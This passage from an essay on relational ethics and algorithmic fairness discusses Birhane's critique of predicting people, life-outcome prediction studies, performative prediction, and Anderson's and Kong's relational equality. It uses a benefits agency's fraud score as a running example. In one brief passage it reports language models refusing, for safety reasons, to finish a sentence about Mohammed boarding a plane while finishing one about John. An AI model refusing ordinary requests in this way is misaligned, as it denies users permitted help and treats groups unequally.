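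Nyamnjoh allows some exceptions, and the most relevant is consent to the use of data. The usual model lets each person decide about their own data, but data about one person also affects others. When the agency next trains its program, Maureen's file will help set the scores of claimants she has never met. She can't consent for them, so the relational proposal is to govern such data jointly, as a shared resource. This is a real change from the usual model, although Nyamnjoh notes that feminist ethics supports it too.

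### Pressure on dissenters

Any ethic of community can be hard on people who disagree with their community. De Vries and colleagues report warnings from some African feminists that the emphasis on community has helped to preserve patriarchy. In research by Mussie and others in Ethiopia, older patients and health professionals described families whose wishes could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the clinician's advice. Consensus has a similar problem, since the last person to disagree may give in because everyone else wants the discussion to end.

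Gyekye has the most direct answer, because he thinks people can judge their community's practices and still have rights against it. Another reply is that people truly share a way of life only by choice. This helps explain what is wrong with forced harmony, but an outsider can't use it to tell whether a quiet daughter agrees with her father or is afraid of him.

An institution therefore has to make disagreement safe. Mussie's assessment would include safeguards against coercion and require communal care to leave room for dissent. A benefits agency that wanted to respect family ties shouldn't assume that a claimant's relatives will support her, because she may have moved out to get away from them. A clinic could ask each patient in private who should take part in a decision, and accept "nobody" as an answer.

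## Birhane's relational critique of predicting and sorting people

Mussie would judge a program by its effect on relationships as well as its accuracy. Birhane, who also draws on ubuntu, doubts that an accurate description of a person always exists for a program to find.

Birhane first set out her critique in *Algorithmic Injustices*, a short paper written with Fred Cummins, a colleague at University College Dublin (Birhane and Cummins, 2019). They made four proposals. People who build algorithms should start from those whom the algorithms harm most. They should try to understand a pattern before using it to predict, for example by asking what explains the patterns in crime records before forecasting crimes. They should accept that algorithms are more than tools, because hiring and policing software helps to settle who counts as "successful" or "criminal". And they should not treat bias,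 fairness and justice as fixed, since what a society thinks fair changes.

In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane reworked the proposals into four tenets:

1. Knowing people depends on relations with them, so it matters who does the knowing, and ethics should start from the people a system harms most.
2. Bias is not a deviation from one correct description.
3. Understanding comes before prediction.
4. Data science alters the social world it describes.

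The main addition is a theory of knowledge, which is meant to explain why better data won't be enough.

### Two ways of knowing people

Birhane contrasts two worldviews. In the "rational" one, which she traces from Plato through Descartes to Newton, a detached observer looks for universal truths and tries to exclude emotions and values. In the "relational" one, people and their circumstances keep changing, and observers are always involved with what they observe. She sees the rational worldview when data scientists choose what is worth measuring, remove context as they clean the data, and then treat the result as neutral.

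Birhane's case against detachment comes partly from Afro-feminist epistemology, a theory of knowledge that starts from the experience of Black women. Collins, its best-known author, thinks subordinate people need wisdom to survive, while the powerful can get by on book learning. Maureen, for example, may not know the rules on overpayments, but she knows which envelopes mean trouble with the rent. Collins also holds that people should develop knowledge in dialogue with their community. In Birhane's summary, "distant statistics" do not take precedence over what a person has lived through.

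The other source is enactive cognitive science, which treats thinking as something living beings do by engaging with their surroundings, rather than as handling symbols inside the head. De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that people also make sense of things together. In one of their examples, two people meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side, which neither of them wants but the encounter keeps going.

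An official might learn something in this way by phoning Maureen and asking about her shifts. The question could make her notice that most of the changes fell on hospital days, which neither of them had known. But some facts about people are better learned by other means. A blood test can show anaemia that neither the patient nor a devoted nurse had noticed, and a payslip is a better guide to Maureen's earnings than a long conversation. So the theory gives good reason to doubt conclusions about her intentions drawn from a file, but much less reason to doubt the file's sums.

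### Bias and the correct description

Birhane disputes the idea that a corrected dataset would solve the problem of bias, which engineers often suggest when they say "bias in, bias out". She objects that this assumes a single correct description of the world from which the data deviate, and she thinks the "correct" description is often just the way things are now. Even if somebody could remove the bias, she would still ask what the tool was for, since an unbiased program can still help to punish people or spy on them.

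Some data scientists have taken up this point. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, choosing not to look for bias, trying to remove it, and simply modelling the patterns in the data all reflect values, so nobody should make these choices alone.

The tenet is too strong as a claim about all bias. Birhane herself cites research which found that pedestrian detection systems make more mistakes with dark-skinned people. There is a correct description of whether somebody is in the road, and the finding is alarming because the systems departed from it.

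"Employable" is different because somebody has to decide what it means before anyone can be right or wrong about it. Maureen's agency made such a decision when it called its predictions of overpayment a "fraud score".

An accurate description can also record an injustice. Suppose claimants in Group A are in fact overpaid more often, because more of them work irregular hours and the agency's form asks for "usual weekly hours". Then the data contain no error for an engineer to fix, but the form is still flawed.

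### Understanding before prediction

A program trained on those records would learn to flag people with irregular hours. Someone who asked why the pattern existed might change the form and so prevent overpayments that the program could only catch afterwards. Birhane wants data scientists to put understanding first in this way, explaining a pattern by looking at its history and the institutions that produced it.

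Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and co-authors give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for which you need to know whether rain is coming but not what causes it. They think many policy problems are like this. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply that they have not come across any such policy problem. The umbrella case is easy because carrying one doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what to do about rain. An agency that predicts overpayment still has to choose between a phone call, a new form and a suspension, and it can't learn from the prediction which would work.

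So the tenet is right about most decisions that institutions make about people, but it would be a poor rule in an emergency. If a hospital could tell which patients were about to collapse, it should send a nurse before looking for the explanation.

### The argument as a whole

Birhane doesn't set her critique out in premises, and she would probably dislike the exercise, but it comes to roughly this:

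- Nobody can reliably predict how a particular person will act, or how their life will go, from records of other people.
- A program that tries to do so mostly carries past patterns forward, including unjust ones.
- When institutions act on a program's categories and predictions, they change the people and the society that it describes.
- The people with the least power suffer most of the resulting harm.

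So builders should first ask why the patterns exist, what the tool is for and whom it will hurt, rather than treat sorting people as a technical task that only needs fewer errors.

In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane supports the claim about prediction with an argument from the philosopher Paul Cilliers. Cilliers held that compressing a complex system always loses some of its complexity, so a perfect model of a person would have to be as complex as the person. But a prediction doesn't need a perfect model. You can predict when a pan of water will boil without tracking every molecule. Birhane partly allows for this. She says she doesn't oppose all prediction, and she accepts that we may be able to predict a person's "general dynamics" in a particular context. The claim therefore needs evidence about the outcomes that institutions try to predict.

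### How well researchers can predict lives

The best-known evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of families in large American cities from the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected until the child was about nine. They asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's grades, eviction and the loss of a job. According to *The InterModel Vigorish*, a paper on measuring accuracy, 160 teams submitted predictions, which the organisers tested on families whose outcomes they had held back.

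*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry for predicting grades had an R² of 0.19. On this scale, guessing the average for every child scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. At 0.19, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

To find out why, they interviewed 40 of the families. They also split the error into two parts. If *X* is a child's record, *Y* the child's actual grades and *f* the program's prediction, then

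$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + E[(f(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2]$$

The first part on the right is *irreducible error*, which comes from children with identical records getting different grades. The second is *learning error*, which comes from the program not having found the true average for children with that record. A better algorithm or more families can reduce only the learning error. Recording more facts about each child can reduce the irreducible error, but then fewer children share each record, so the averages are harder to learn.

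The interviews showed what was missing from the data. One girl, Bella, lost her father after researchers had collected the last of the data used for prediction, and she then did badly at school. Charles took his classes online in the basement one term, played video games, and got much lower grades than the program predicted. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest option, but it didn't convey that they fought at home and that her mother sometimes called the police.

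Several of these facts are about relationships, which a relational theorist will find encouraging, but better questions about relationships wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the death of Bella's father.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) later broadened the result in *Machine Learning Models ... Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, which used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For the median outcome, the elaborate models improved R² by only 0.01 over a model that used a single fact.

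*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that was not limited to a few thousand families, which may have been too few for accurate prediction. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government records on about six million people. The best program found 64% of those who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one. A large language model trained on people's life histories did slightly worse.

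Other teams used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, and their best program did better. It also made smaller errors than the best program trained on government records when the organisers tested both on the same people. The survey's main advantage was that it included people's answers about whether they intended to have a child. De Jaegher would want more than a survey answer, but asking people about their plans still helped researchers more than using records from a whole country.

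Chance also limits how accurate predictions can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and found that even someone who knew everybody's intentions would make some wrong predictions. The best programs fell well short of that limit, so better data and newer methods may improve on them.

Other outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports success using essays by Britons born in 1958. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland is an accurate but unfair aging marker* (2024) used detailed health and social records to predict who would die within a year. By contrast, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) used basic social facts to predict how long people would live, with an R² of only 0.013. Both studies concern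 death, but the Finnish one looked only at the next twelve months and had medical records.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore seems right to conclude that the Challenge doesn't show life outcomes to be *inherently* unpredictable. The Challenge does support the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people, and Birhane's critique depends only on that claim.

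Even so, a poor prediction can be useful. The agency overpaid 7.5% of all its claimants but 30% of those it flagged, so a flagged claimant is four times as likely as the average claimant to have been overpaid. That makes a flag a sensible basis for choosing whose file to read first, but a bad basis for stopping someone's income, because 70% of flagged claimants were not overpaid.

Officials can't foresee a father's death either. Lundberg and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to human predictions as much as to a program's. They cite an estimate that replacing judges with a model in bail decisions could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase in crime. So unpredictability is a reason against basing decisions on any predictions, including people's.

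### Against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues accept that conclusion for one type of system, which they call *predictive optimization*. These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that individual. From 387 reports and articles, they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS. They found at least partial evidence of each of seven flaws in all eight. Some of the examples of these flaws below come from other systems.

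| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | A court that sets higher bail because of a risk score may make reoffending more likely |
| The data measure the wrong thing | ImpactPro, a health care tool, predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some districts, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind a pretrial tool |
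| The outcome is hard to predict | A tool for detecting sepsis did much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed |
| Technical fixes leave the inequality between groups in place | Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate, after criticism of a similar tool elsewhere |
| People can't contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
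| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after the ones they had |

Wang and colleagues want developers to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they say instead that the systems fail on their own terms, meaning that they don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

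Putting the burden of proof on developers seems reasonable when the decision is serious, since they have the data and the people affected usually don't. But eight cases, chosen for their large consequences, can't show that every system has all seven flaws. Written rules and human officials have several of these flaws too; for example, many people have appealed unsuccessfully against decisions made without computers.

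Strictly speaking, Maureen's agency falls outside the definition, because it estimates whether it has already overpaid her. An investigator can find that out, so the limits on predicting the future don't apply to her case. She has stronger grounds to object to the label, the suspension and the lack of any chance to contest it.

A hiring program that Amazon abandoned in 2018 is a well-known example of Birhane's claim that programs carry the past forward. It had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it discriminated against women. But people also have only the past to learn from, as the historian Lorraine Daston says in a remark Birhane quotes. Still, people can decide that a past pattern was wrong and stop following it, as Amazon's staff eventually did.

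### Categories that change people

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classifications become part of everyday life until hardly anyone notices them. People who use a form see its boxes, but not the earlier arguments over what to include. One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned each person a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. They use the word *torque* for the strain on people whose lives don't fit their official category, such as relatives who were assigned different races.

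Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, used the term *looping effect* for the way classifying people changes them, which in turn changes the classification. A person may behave differently after a diagnosis, whereas calling a particle a quark doesn't change how it behaves. Hacking's main example was multiple personality. As doctors and television made the diagnosis familiar, more patients described their troubles in its terms and often reported more personalities than earlier patients had. Doctors then revised their account of the condition to fit the new patients.

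Wang and colleagues imagine a similar loop in a state that grants driving licences by predicted risk instead of age. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more chances, which cancels out the gain in safety.

People usually have to know about a category to respond to it in this way. Maureen's letter didn't mention her score, so she couldn't adapt to it. But a secret prediction can still change what happens to someone. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020, and Birhane uses their work to argue that predictions help create the future they describe.

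Suppose a lender charges people more if its model predicts that they will default, and the higher payments push some of them into default. In one group, 5% would default anyway, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. The lender starts by predicting 5%, and 7.5% default. It retrains the model, predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, which matches the actual default rate.

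At that point an auditor would find the score perfectly calibrated, although half of the defaults would not have happened without it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction *performatively stable*. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction if people's circumstances respond weakly enough to the model and the training method meets certain conditions. If each point of predicted risk had added a full point of actual risk, the lender's figure would have risen by five points with each retraining.

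This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a score only by its accuracy. But a prediction can also change things for the better. A college that predicts which students will drop out may help them stay, and a diagnosis of dyslexia may get a child extra time in exams. So the premise implies that institutions are responsible for how their categories affect people, but not that the effects are always bad.

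Automated gender recognition, software that labels faces "male" or "female", shows how the critique differs from an audit of error rates. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A company could respond by training its software on more pictures of darker-skinned women, but that wouldn't answer the objection in studies by Os Keyes and others, which Birhane also cites. They object to the task itself, because the software treats gender as fixed and readable from a face, which excludes many trans people.

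Suppose a gym puts such software on the door of its women's changing room, and the software keeps turning away a trans woman and a woman with short hair and a strong jaw. One of them starts wearing more make-up and the other joins a different gym. When the company retrains the software on pictures of the remaining members, it seems more accurate than before, because the people it used to misclassify have changed their appearance or left.

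The gym could ask people their gender instead. In 2020, Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, saying that nobody can infer gender from appearance. But the harm depends on what the label controls. A shop that used the same software only to count its male and female customers would misclassify many of them but probably change very few lives.

Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that employers often use automated interviews to hire shop and call centre workers, but rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. An audit of any single program would not show which workers suffer most.

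### St Johns's objections

St Johns, in *Against Relationality*, accepts that Western rationality has a long connection with colonialism, but thinks Birhane caricatures the West. Max Weber, Hannah Arendt, Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer all criticised that rationality from within. The term "lived experience" comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who thought such experience could coexist with rational explanation. St Johns concludes that Birhane relies on the tradition she rejects.

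Birhane partly answers this. Her relational sources include Bakhtin, European cognitive scientists and the science of complex systems, so she doesn't claim that relational thinking is foreign to the West. She says the boundary between the two worldviews is fuzzy. She also mentions an idea that links them, the philosopher Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity", which holds that researchers should examine their own social position as part of being objective.

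Still, she repeatedly calls the rational worldview "Western", so a reader could easily come away with the picture St Johns attacks. Bayrau and Chinganga, in *Introduction to GRACE’s Discussion of Abeba Birhane’s “Algorithmic Injustice”*, largely agree with Birhane but struggle to separate relational ethics from rationality. They say that, as African scientists, they benefit from statistical methods in some settings and think communally in others. Birhane's claims about prediction and categories don't depend on whether she has been fair to Descartes.

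St Johns also warns that appeals to "lived experience" have served illiberal causes. The German writer Ernst Jünger, who despised liberal democracy, wrote about the First World War as an inner experience. St Johns argues that if experience were the main test of right and wrong, ethics would become relativistic and rival groups would set their experiences against each other.

People have also used statistics for bad causes, including eugenics, so a history of misuse doesn't show which source of knowledge to trust. Birhane denies being a relativist, and keeping definitions of fairness open to revision doesn't make her one. Similarly, doctors have revised the threshold for high blood pressure without concluding that health is a matter of opinion.

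But the worry about rival groups remains. Birhane would give most weight to the people a system harms most, because she thinks they are better placed to recognise injustice. Identifying them requires comparing different groups' losses, which no group can do from its own experience alone.

This is why St Johns's last objection is the most damaging. Nobody could establish without counting that Black women in the United States have the highest rate of complications in pregnancy. Similarly, Maureen knows that she lost six weeks' income, but she would need the table to see that correctly paid claimants in Group A are flagged twice as often as those in Group B.

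Birhane doesn't reject all statistics, and statistics revealed several of the injustices she lists. For example, a study found that a health care program gave Black patients less extra help than equally sick white patients. A patient would hardly have noticed this, because patients don't see one another's scores. So Birhane should drop the suggestion that experience generally takes precedence over statistics. Statistics are better at showing that a gap exists, while people's experience may help to explain it and show how it harms them.

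### Comparing systems without "solutions"

Birhane says that she offers critical analysis and not "solutions", and she complains that data scientists tend to ignore problems presented without a solution. Her complaint is fair, since a doctor can know that a treatment doesn't work without having a better one. But an agency that classifies people still has to decide what to do, even if it only carries on as before.

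Birhane's questions about what a tool is for, who benefits and who is harmed do help with some choices. Suppose the agency could use the same model either to open fraud investigations or to offer claimants help with their forms. The model would be equally accurate in both cases, so an audit of its errors would show no difference. Birhane would still prefer the offer of help.

Birhane's critique is useful for ranking purposes, but comparing two systems with the same purpose also requires statistics. If the agency had to choose between a fraud model that wrongly flagged 210 people and one that wrongly flagged 150, it would need those figures as well as her questions. To choose between a model and a team of officials, it would need to know how often the officials wrongly accuse people, and whom. Birhane can accept this, because she allows that technical work can be part of the remedy.

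Narayanan has tried to turn a similar critique into a research programme. He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. The state would still be locking people up for crimes they hadn't committed, and would still have to justify that. He thinks researchers should study how to design the whole bureaucracy surrounding an algorithm, including the appeals process, and use social science methods to find out what happens to the people it affects.

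*Precision justice* quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's call for predictive tools that evaluate "the production of risk by institutions" instead of the risk that individuals pose. Maureen's agency could train a model on its own forms, letters and offices to find which tend to lead to overpayments. If the model wrongly flagged a form, someone would spend an afternoon rereading it unnecessarily, but nobody would lose their rent money.

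## Relational equality and the harm of being ranked as inferior

An investigation can humiliate Maureen. Relational egalitarians would say that the agency treated her as a lesser citizen, and that this would have been wrong even if she hadn't lost any money.

### Anderson against luck egalitarianism

Anderson developed her theory of equality in opposition to luck egalitarians, who aim to make up for bad luck. Arneson (1999), one of the philosophers she attacked, explains that this means only bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Anderson argues that a state with this aim would fail to respect its citizens equally, even though the aim sounds humane in cases such as being born blind.

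Elizabeth Anderson argues that luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be compensated for undeserved bad luck, would abandon people whose troubles were their own fault, such as a careless driver with no insurance, and would help others on the grounds that they are inferior. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends disabled people a cheque, with a letter saying that their lives are less worth living than other people's. The state would also have to pry into how responsible each person was for their situation to decide who deserved help, and people would have a reason to present themselves as helpless. Anderson compares this to the Poor Laws, under which people could get relief only by accepting inferior status.

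The people in the story get their money, so the cheque isn't the problem. A luck egalitarian could reply that a tactful state would leave out the letter, but the state would still be acting for the reasons in the letter.

For Anderson, the point of equality is to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and to create a community in which they stand as equals. She thinks egalitarian movements have fought for this, since they opposed systems that ranked people by worth, such as caste and aristocracy. Citizens therefore owe one another whatever they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals. She describes these needs using the economist Amartya Sen's idea of *capabilities*, the things a person is really free to do or be. Not every capability is owed. Society doesn't have to provide card lessons, for example, because being bad at cards doesn't put anyone under another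 person's power.

The guarantee holds for all law-abiding citizens throughout their lives, so a fair start isn't enough. Six weeks without an income would matter even if the agency later paid Maureen in full. Anderson also wants the remedy to match the injustice. Back payment would return Maureen's money, but it wouldn't correct the way the agency had treated her.

Anderson says in a footnote that equals needn't go on listening to someone who has proved dishonest, but that everyone starts with the benefit of the doubt. People can lose it only on demonstrated grounds, and must have a chance to win it back. She is writing about public discussion, but the rule would suit a benefits office well. Maureen lost the benefit of the doubt because of what the agency had found in other people's files.

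### Esteem, standing and domination

In a 2012 chapter, Anderson distinguished three kinds of social hierarchy, which Kong applies to machine learning. In a hierarchy of *esteem*, publicly accepted stereotypes mark some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of *standing*, institutions give some groups' interests more weight than others'. In a hierarchy of *domination*, some people live under the arbitrary and unaccountable authority of others.

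Maureen's agency could support all three. If it boasts about how many "fraud suspects" its program has found, it encourages the belief that claimants are cheats. When it chose the label, it counted the money the state might lose but not the weeks claimants might go without an income. It could also stop her payments without having to justify this to her. Naudts (2024), who also draws on relational equality, proposes procedures that would let people state their needs and experiences in ways that others hear and recognise.

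People can suffer domination without suffering any other harm. A claimant whom the agency never flags still depends on its goodwill.

Not every ranking creates a hierarchy in Anderson's sense, which is a lasting inequality between groups that laws, norms and habits keep in place. A violin competition ranks the players without making the losers a lower class. A risk score doesn't in itself rank anybody's worth, and a single flag doesn't create a hierarchy, but sending such letters to people with irregular jobs year after year might. The boundary isn't very clear. Wilson (2024), reviewing Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, remarks that social equality is still hard to define after a quarter of a century of work.

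### Injustice without a culprit

Hierarchies can persist even when hardly anybody intends them to. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young illustrated this in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) with the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she can no longer pay, and she faces homelessness.

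The developer and the landlords may all have acted lawfully, and some may have been kind to her. Young calls an injustice *structural* when social processes put large groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more power or opportunity.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that fairness metrics don't address this kind of injustice, because they mostly come from theories of distributive justice. Kasirzadeh's example is a loan applicant called Mandy. Suppose Sandy also applied for a loan, at a bank that had equalised its error rates between groups. The bank might still refuse her, and its prediction could be accurate, because someone on the edge of homelessness is more likely to miss a payment.

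Kong takes another example from *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. A study of the ride-hailing company Uber found that women drivers earned less than men. It attributed the gap to experience, speed and location, and concluded that the algorithm did not discriminate. But women may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform. People may judge them more harshly for driving fast, and they may avoid some profitable areas where they feel unsafe. An algorithm that paid everyone by the same rules would still pay women less because of these disadvantages.

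Young wanted everyone who takes part in such processes to share responsibility for changing them, since there may be nobody to blame. Kasirzadeh adopts Young's four criteria for deciding who should do what: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In Maureen's case, the managers have the power to change the threshold. People with steady jobs are privileged because the program treats their hours as normal. Maureen has an interest in change, and the claimants' association can organise people to demand it. The criteria give each of them something to do, but don't determine what happens if the managers refuse.

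### Kong's argument

Kong combines these ideas with a distinction that Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues drew in 2017. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds a good or an opportunity from members of a group, as when a job-search program makes men more visible to employers than women. *Representational harm* occurs when a system portrays or treats a group as lower in standing, whatever it allocates. The argument runs:

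1. Unfair machine learning is wrong because it sustains structural inequality.
2. Structural inequality shows itself in allocative and representational harms.
3. Distributive equality explains why allocative harms are wrong, but not why representational harms are.
4. Relational equality explains what is wrong with representational harms, which help to keep some groups in an inferior position.

So fairness in machine learning needs relational as well as distributive equality.

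One event can involve both a material loss and the harm of being ranked as inferior. A group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software wrongly marked harmless videos as adult content if they contained words such as "gay". The makers lost advertising income. If the allegation is right, the software also treated any mention of their lives as indecent.

The list of harms seems incomplete, because domination is hard to fit into it. The agency has unaccountable power over a claimant even before it uses that power to withhold anything from her, and even if it never portrays her in any way. Kong reasonably treats domination as part of the underlying structure, but someone who looked only for the two harms could then miss Maureen's main complaint.

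It is also debatable whether fairness needs both kinds of equality. Zhang, whom Kong discusses, thinks relational equality is enough. Kong worries that people who hold this view will neglect allocative harms, much as some Marxists neglected racism and sexism by treating them as by-products of class. This is a practical reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the theory wrong. Anderson objects to unequal shares when they put some people at others' mercy, and that covers most of the allocative harms Kong describes. Her objection wouldn't cover a case where one of two equally respected and prosperous groups got slightly better loans for no good reason.

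### Four representational harms

Kong divides representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying. The first two mainly support hierarchies of esteem, and the others hierarchies of standing.

Translation programs have often stereotyped men and women. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so when someone translates "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the result is often "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". This makes the more prestigious job look like a man's job. Kong, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, argues that even an accurate stereotype can help keep a group in a lower social position. On this view, the translations can be harmful even if most doctors are men and the program's guess is sensible.

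To *demean* a group is to portray it as deserving less respect. In exploratory tests, Kong's research team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. No one can defend this pattern as accurate, because the stories were fiction.

A system *erases* a group by leaving it out. A 2022 study found that people who searched for "lesbian wedding" mostly saw heterosexual weddings. The search engine served one group poorly, though it may have served others well. This failure is more serious for people whom other institutions also overlook, but on its own it might be just a bad search result.

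*Reifying* an identity means treating it as fixed and natural. For example, some airport body scanners require a security officer to choose "male" or "female" for each traveller. The scanner then checks for anything unusual for a body of that sex. A nonbinary traveller, whose needs the designers did not have in mind, may set off the alarm whichever button the officer presses and have to undergo an extra search.

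Kong says that any one of these four is enough to show that representational harm has occurred. This is a low bar for an argument about lasting inequality, since one clumsy translation doesn't sustain a hierarchy. But a popular program may repeat the same mistake to millions of people, which makes the mistake more like a social norm than a single translator's error.

### Respect as something to distribute

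A defender of distributive equality could object that we can distribute more than money. On this view, respect is a good, demeaning portrayals are a burden, and every group should get an equal share of both.

Like Anderson, Kong answers that esteem and standing exist between people and so can't be divided among them. This isn't decisive, because a place in a queue also exists only in relation to other places, and we can still ask who should get which. Kong adds that the reason to give everyone *equal* respect is that people are moral equals, which is the principle behind relational equality. But luck egalitarians can accept that principle too.

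A better answer is that equal shares can leave everyone subject to disrespect. If the agency changed its thresholds so that correctly paid claimants in Groups A and B ran the same risk of an accusing letter, it would distribute the disrespect equally, but every claimant would still be at the mercy of its officials. The distributive egalitarian could reply that officials have too much power compared with claimants, but officials need more power to run a benefits system. The important question is whether they have to give reasons for using it and whether anyone can overrule them. We could call this a distribution of power and accountability, but we would have to know how officials should treat claimants before we could say which distribution was right.

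Engineers who treat representation as a matter of proportions have also produced some odd results. If an image program draws shoplifters as poor South Asian women, making half of them rich white men does little for South Asian women. Kong reports that some language models refused for safety reasons to finish a sentence about why Mohammed got into a plane, but readily finished it for John, saying he was going to Hawaii. In 2024, Google's Gemini model drew an Asian Nazi soldier after Google had tried to make the people in its pictures more diverse.

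### Changes to how people build systems

Kong therefore wants changes at every stage of building and using a system. When developers collect data, they should work with the people the data describe. In the Masakhane project, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries have gathered and checked material for translating African languages. Translation quality also affects allocation, since a jobseeker may lose out if a program translates CVs into German well from English but badly from Igbo. Kong warns that some companies consult people only for show.

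Before building a system, developers should imagine how it could harm the different people involved. In one trial, developers used a tool that combined a language model with paid online workers to describe such harms, and said it revealed some they would have missed. Kong also wants users to learn how a system's language and categories can favour one group.

Kong recommends that designers let users see the "seams", such as disagreements between sources, instead of a single answer that hides them. Maureen's agency could show its officials that one model scores her at 0.31 and another at 0.12. After release, developers should keep asking the people affected what has gone wrong and make changes.

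Most of these proposals suit programs that produce text or pictures better than they suit a fraud score. Collecting more data about people like Maureen could mean watching them more closely, and none of the proposals limits what the agency may do to someone it has flagged. Anderson's benefit-of-the-doubt rule would help Maureen more, because the agency would need demonstrated grounds before it stopped paying her.

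### People who belong to no subordinated group

Suppose a car insurer's program wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more expensive accidents. Kong thinks the insurer has a financial reason to correct the mistake but has not ethically failed the drivers, because no structural inequality is involved. Likewise, Anderson's 2012 chapter distinguishes structural inequality from a single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes.

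Another driver commutes at irregular hours to a low-paid job, through districts the insurer rates as unsafe. If the insurer tracks her car, it will charge her more. Kassam and Marino (2022) discuss this case, from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*. The insurer's prediction of her risk may be accurate, but because Black Americans are poorer on average, more of them would pay the higher premiums. Kassam and Marino judge an algorithm by whether using it worsens or eases racial stratification, not by whether its metrics match between groups, so by their test an accurate premium can be worse than a mistaken one.

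Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, gives another reason to consider which group is affected. Calling Asian people good at maths repeats a harmful stereotype, but saying the same of women doesn't. By contrast, a hiring gap can harm any group.

But this doesn't show that people outside subordinated groups have no moral complaint. Suppose a bank's fraud program freezes the account of Julian, a well-paid surveyor from the majority group. His mortgage payment fails, and nobody at the bank will explain the freeze. Kong's argument does little to support his complaint, although the bank treated him much as the agency treated Maureen. If we counted bank customers as a subordinated group, nearly everyone would belong to one.

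Anderson's 1999 account of equality handles this case better, because it holds that equals owe each other a justification whatever groups they belong to, and the bank gave Julian none. Her later account of hierarchy does not cover his case, because it is limited to lasting inequalities between groups. A relational egalitarian could use the earlier account to explain what the two cases have in common, and the later one to explain why Maureen's is worse. Many people already think benefit claimants are likely to be fraudsters, and the letter confirmed that view, whereas nobody thinks this of surveyors.

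### Imposing equality on people who reject it

Many citizens don't think inequality is wrong in itself. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) argue that regulators and campaigners often have no right to impose egalitarian ideas of bias on these citizens.

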